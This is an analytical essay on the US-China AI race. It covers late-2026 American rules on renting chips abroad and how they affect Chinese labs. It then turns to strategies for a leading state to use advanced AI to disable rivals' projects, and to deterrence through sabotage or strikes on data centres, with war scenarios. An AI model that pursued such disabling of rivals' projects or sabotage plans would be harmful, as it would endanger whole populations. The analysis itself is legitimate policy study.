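Until late 2026, American controls restricted which chips Chinese companies could buy but mostly let them rent the same chips in other countries. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* cites an estimate that China gets 23% of its computing power this way, with about two-thirds of that share coming from South-east Asia.

In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that runs export controls, issued a rule against such rentals. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. As The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The Business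 Times puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, and renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid the rule.

ChinaTalk's figures allow a rough guess at the effect. They equate a sixteenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each of the four doublings. If China lost all the chips it rents abroad, the American advantage would become 1/0.77, or 1.3, times as large. That is about two-fifths of a doubling, which would add about 1.2 months to the lead. If the rented share had first grown to 32%, the same estimate's projection for 2027, losing it would add about 1.8 months.

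Some companies would lose far more than the average. Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers. A person with knowledge of its operations said the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all overseas access. The same person thought its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until about the middle of 2027.

Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases wouldn't necessarily double its average lag behind the leader. Suppose each Moonshot model is five months behind on the day it comes out, and the lag grows by a day each day until the next release. The lag would average eight months with releases every six months, and 11 months with releases every 12. The increase would be larger if Moonshot also had to train weaker models.

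The rule could also push Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which was already late, into 2027. Like Moonshot's figures, this is a forecast from an unnamed source, and the rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effects.

### How firmly the controls hold

Data centres that already rented chips to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and American officials will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the American government's current name for AI.) The rule may also be open to legal challenge. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the agency used to advise that export controls didn't cover renting out computing power, and had asked Congress for a law to change this.

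The United States also loosened its controls in the same year. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The conditions in the Federal Register cap those sales at half of what American customers receive. A leader that relies on its government to hold rivals back can't count on the policy staying the same from year to year.

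The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that Asian data centres are offering American buyers the capacity that Chinese companies can no longer rent. The hourly rent of a leading Nvidia chip, the B300, fell by 7% after the end of October, to $7.19, according to one index, though rents had started to fall before the rule. American developers would gain little from these chips. If America has nine times as much AI computing power as China, as Parrack estimates, all the computing power China rents abroad would add less than 3% to the American total.

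Even after that fall, a B300 cost 58% more to rent than a year earlier. High prices hurt a poor developer more than a rich one, so leaders can hold rivals back by buying what they need. Governments can also reserve scarce inputs. Exporters who want to sell H200s to China must show that making them won't take factory capacity away from American customers.

Lobbying for barriers to entry would work mainly against domestic rivals. If a safety rule costs every developer $50 million a year, a company that spends $50 billion will hardly notice, while a start-up that spends $100 million will lose half its budget. But a Chinese developer that doesn't sell in America can ignore an American safety rule.

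### Training on Huawei's chips

Chinese developers were short of chips well before the November rule. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, executives named limited computing capacity and American export controls as their main obstacles. The Decoder reports that America's infrastructure is ten to a hundred times larger than China's. Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought the biggest technical problem was China's lack of advanced chipmaking machines. If he is right, better chip designs won't help much until China can manufacture the chips in large numbers.

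DeepSeek has already tried to do without American chips. In 2025 Chinese officials encouraged it to use Huawei's, but it failed to train its next model on them and postponed the release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but they couldn't complete a training run either, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's to run the finished model.

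Even that division of labour helps Chinese companies. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, also from 2025, argued that the chip shortage hurt them most when they tried to serve customers, and every Huawei chip that answers customers' questions can free an Nvidia chip for training. Tom's Hardware reports that by late 2026 DeepSeek was going further and adapting its software to CANN, Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's programming platform.

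Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen soon, but expects the switch to make Chinese developers less vulnerable to supply restrictions later.

Chan thinks the controls protect the American lead now but weaken America's ability to protect it later. Whether they help the leader overall depends on when AI takes over most AI research. If this happens in 2028, while Huawei's systems are still unreliable, the controls will have limited followers' supply of chips in the years that matter most. By 2035, however, China may have a chip industry that American rules can't restrict, financed in part by buyers who could no longer get Nvidia's chips.

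The licence deadline in February could help show whether the controls are holding Chinese developers back. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If the controls are the cause, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall further behind the Americans than Zhipu and DeepSeek do. If all four fall behind equally, the cause is more likely something they share, such as tighter safeguards against distillation.

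### Using a short lead to stop everyone else

Export controls only slow rivals down, but in the dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe, the leader stops them altogether. How quickly rivals had been catching up would then hardly matter, because even one that was a month behind would be stopped before it caught up.

Aschenbrenner hopes to avoid an attack. He wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and stay out of China's internal affairs, and China would accept limits on its own AI. He thinks China would agree because it would know it couldn't win.

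Either plan has to fit within the lead. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when it builds an AI that could disable its rivals' projects. It spends two months testing whether the AI does what it is told, two months deciding and preparing, and one month acting. That leaves a month to spare. If followers have sped up enough to cut the lead to six weeks, the leader runs out of time before it finishes testing. AI might shorten the testing, but heads of government would still need time to decide. The rivals also need only an AI good enough to defend them, even if it is less capable than the leader's.

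The leader must also be willing to use its advantage against rivals. The United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and a government with superior AI would face a similar choice. It would have to attack or threaten a country that had not attacked it, relying on weapons that nobody had used in war. A company would need its government's consent or enough power to act without it.

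Threatening a rival is less violent than attacking it but reveals more, because the leader has to show at least part of what its AI can do to frighten the rival into stopping. The rival then learns what is possible and what it must defend against. If the rival doesn't believe the demonstration, the leader has to either back down or attack when the rival is expecting it.

Holding a rival back would be much more dangerous if it had nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Even a small chance of failure would matter a great deal, because a single missed submarine could destroy several cities. If the leader had a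 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would find all ten only about 60% of the time.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that Aschenbrenner takes too much for granted. He seems to assume that China won't attack before America has superintelligence, and that America could then intimidate China, or disarm it and overthrow its government, without unacceptable harm. He also assumes that the US government would use its lead to make AI safe, though the Trump administration has shown little interest in that.

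### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would try to sabotage a leader's AI project before it succeeded, because the only state with superintelligence might overwhelm the others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The sabotage might start with covert cyberattacks but would escalate in the end to strikes on data centres. Since every great power could do this to every other, none could expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so none should make one.

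They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. If they are right, a leader could stay ahead for years but could never use its lead to subdue the others, so followers would be safe without catching up. Followers, too, could use obstruction to hold back the leader.

The proposal has drawn several replies, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. One problem is that rivals have to time sabotage correctly. A state can see missiles coming, but AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, and assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Rivals may act too late if they wait for clear proof that a project is close to dominance, but acting on weak evidence may start a conflict over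 a project that was never a threat.

Sabotage also has to achieve more than nuclear retaliation does. A nuclear power can deter an attack if it can hurt the attacker badly enough, even if it can't save itself, but sabotage that only hurts the leader doesn't protect anyone. If sabotage delays a leader with a six-month lead by two months, the leader is still four months ahead and now knows to guard its data centres better. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks alone would be enough. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave saboteurs with too many targets.

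If cyberattacks fail, the lagging country can still threaten to bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over work that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war to stop the other from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The lagging government would have to recognise the danger early enough, so a credible threat depends on good intelligence about the leader's progress.

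Deterrence by sabotage therefore looks much weaker than nuclear deterrence, though it could still matter. A leader that sees a one in five chance of losing its main data centres, or of a war, might well hesitate. It might also hide its work or spread it over more sites, making it harder for rivals to tell how close it was.

### Coalitions against a leader

Followers could also join forces, but their combined computing power would still fall short of the leader's if the leader were the United States. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts America's share of the world's AI chip cluster capacity at about 75% as of May 2025 and China's at 15%. All other countries combined, including China, would then have about a third as much as America.

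They would have more influence through the supply chain. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the European Union, Japan, South Korea and others hope to gain an advantage in parts of the industry such as chips or energy. If several of them withheld what they supply, they could slow the leader without attacking it. But many of these countries are American allies, and the leader could retaliate. Segal notes that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models and computing power. A coalition would probably work only if its members feared the leader more than they feared losing access to its AI.

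### The risk of war

Rendall and colleagues accept that a race for superintelligence might not lead to war. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, see no way to destroy a rival's programme, or be too afraid of nuclear retaliation to try. But states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, and the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The danger of war would be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, because waiting would seem increasingly dangerous.

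Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that preventive war is more likely if the leader can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. Such a promise would be hard to believe, since the leader could break it once nobody could resist. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might help states make binding commitments, but it would have to do so before a rival decided to strike.

War could also start without anyone planning it. Militaries that use more AI will have less time to think in a crisis, and a state that is falling behind may be tempted to automate its nuclear launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Secret cyberattacks could also disable a government's forces without its knowledge, so that both sides might expect to win.

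Taiwan is the most likely place for such a crisis because so much of the world's chip supply depends on it. Export controls may add to the danger. If they keep China from buying Taiwan's best chips, China would lose less than America from a war that shut down the factories, so it would have less reason to avoid one. Rendall and colleagues judge that a race would make war over the island more likely, though they don't say by how much.

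### Evidence about obstruction by advanced AI

The catch-up record can't show whether a leader could use AI to stop its rivals, because no leader in that record had AI capable of doing so. Apart from export controls, followers were free to work, and they caught up. The record is more useful for estimating how many months a leader would have to act.

Researchers could test how much a lead of a few months would help an attacker. They could build copies of well-defended networks and give the defenders the best models available on one date and the attackers models from three, six or 12 months later. If attackers with models a year newer rarely did serious damage, a short lead would be much less threatening. If models three months newer were usually enough to do such damage, the claim that a lead of months could be decisive would be far stronger. Even that result would not settle the question,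 because a real rival could also respond with military force.

Evidence about how well projects recover from damage would help to judge whether a leader could stop its rivals and whether they could sabotage the leader. AI companies already suffer power failures, faulty chips and interrupted training runs. If they published how long each incident delayed their work, others could estimate how much damage would set a project back by six months. Researchers could also study past attacks on nuclear programmes, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, to see how often the victim gave up and how often it rebuilt in secret.

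It is harder to find out whether a government would act. Exercises with serving officials could show how long they take to agree that a rival's AI project is dangerous, and what they are willing to do about it. Officials may be bolder in an exercise than they would be with real cities at risk, so the exercises are probably a better guide to how long officials would take than to what they would choose.
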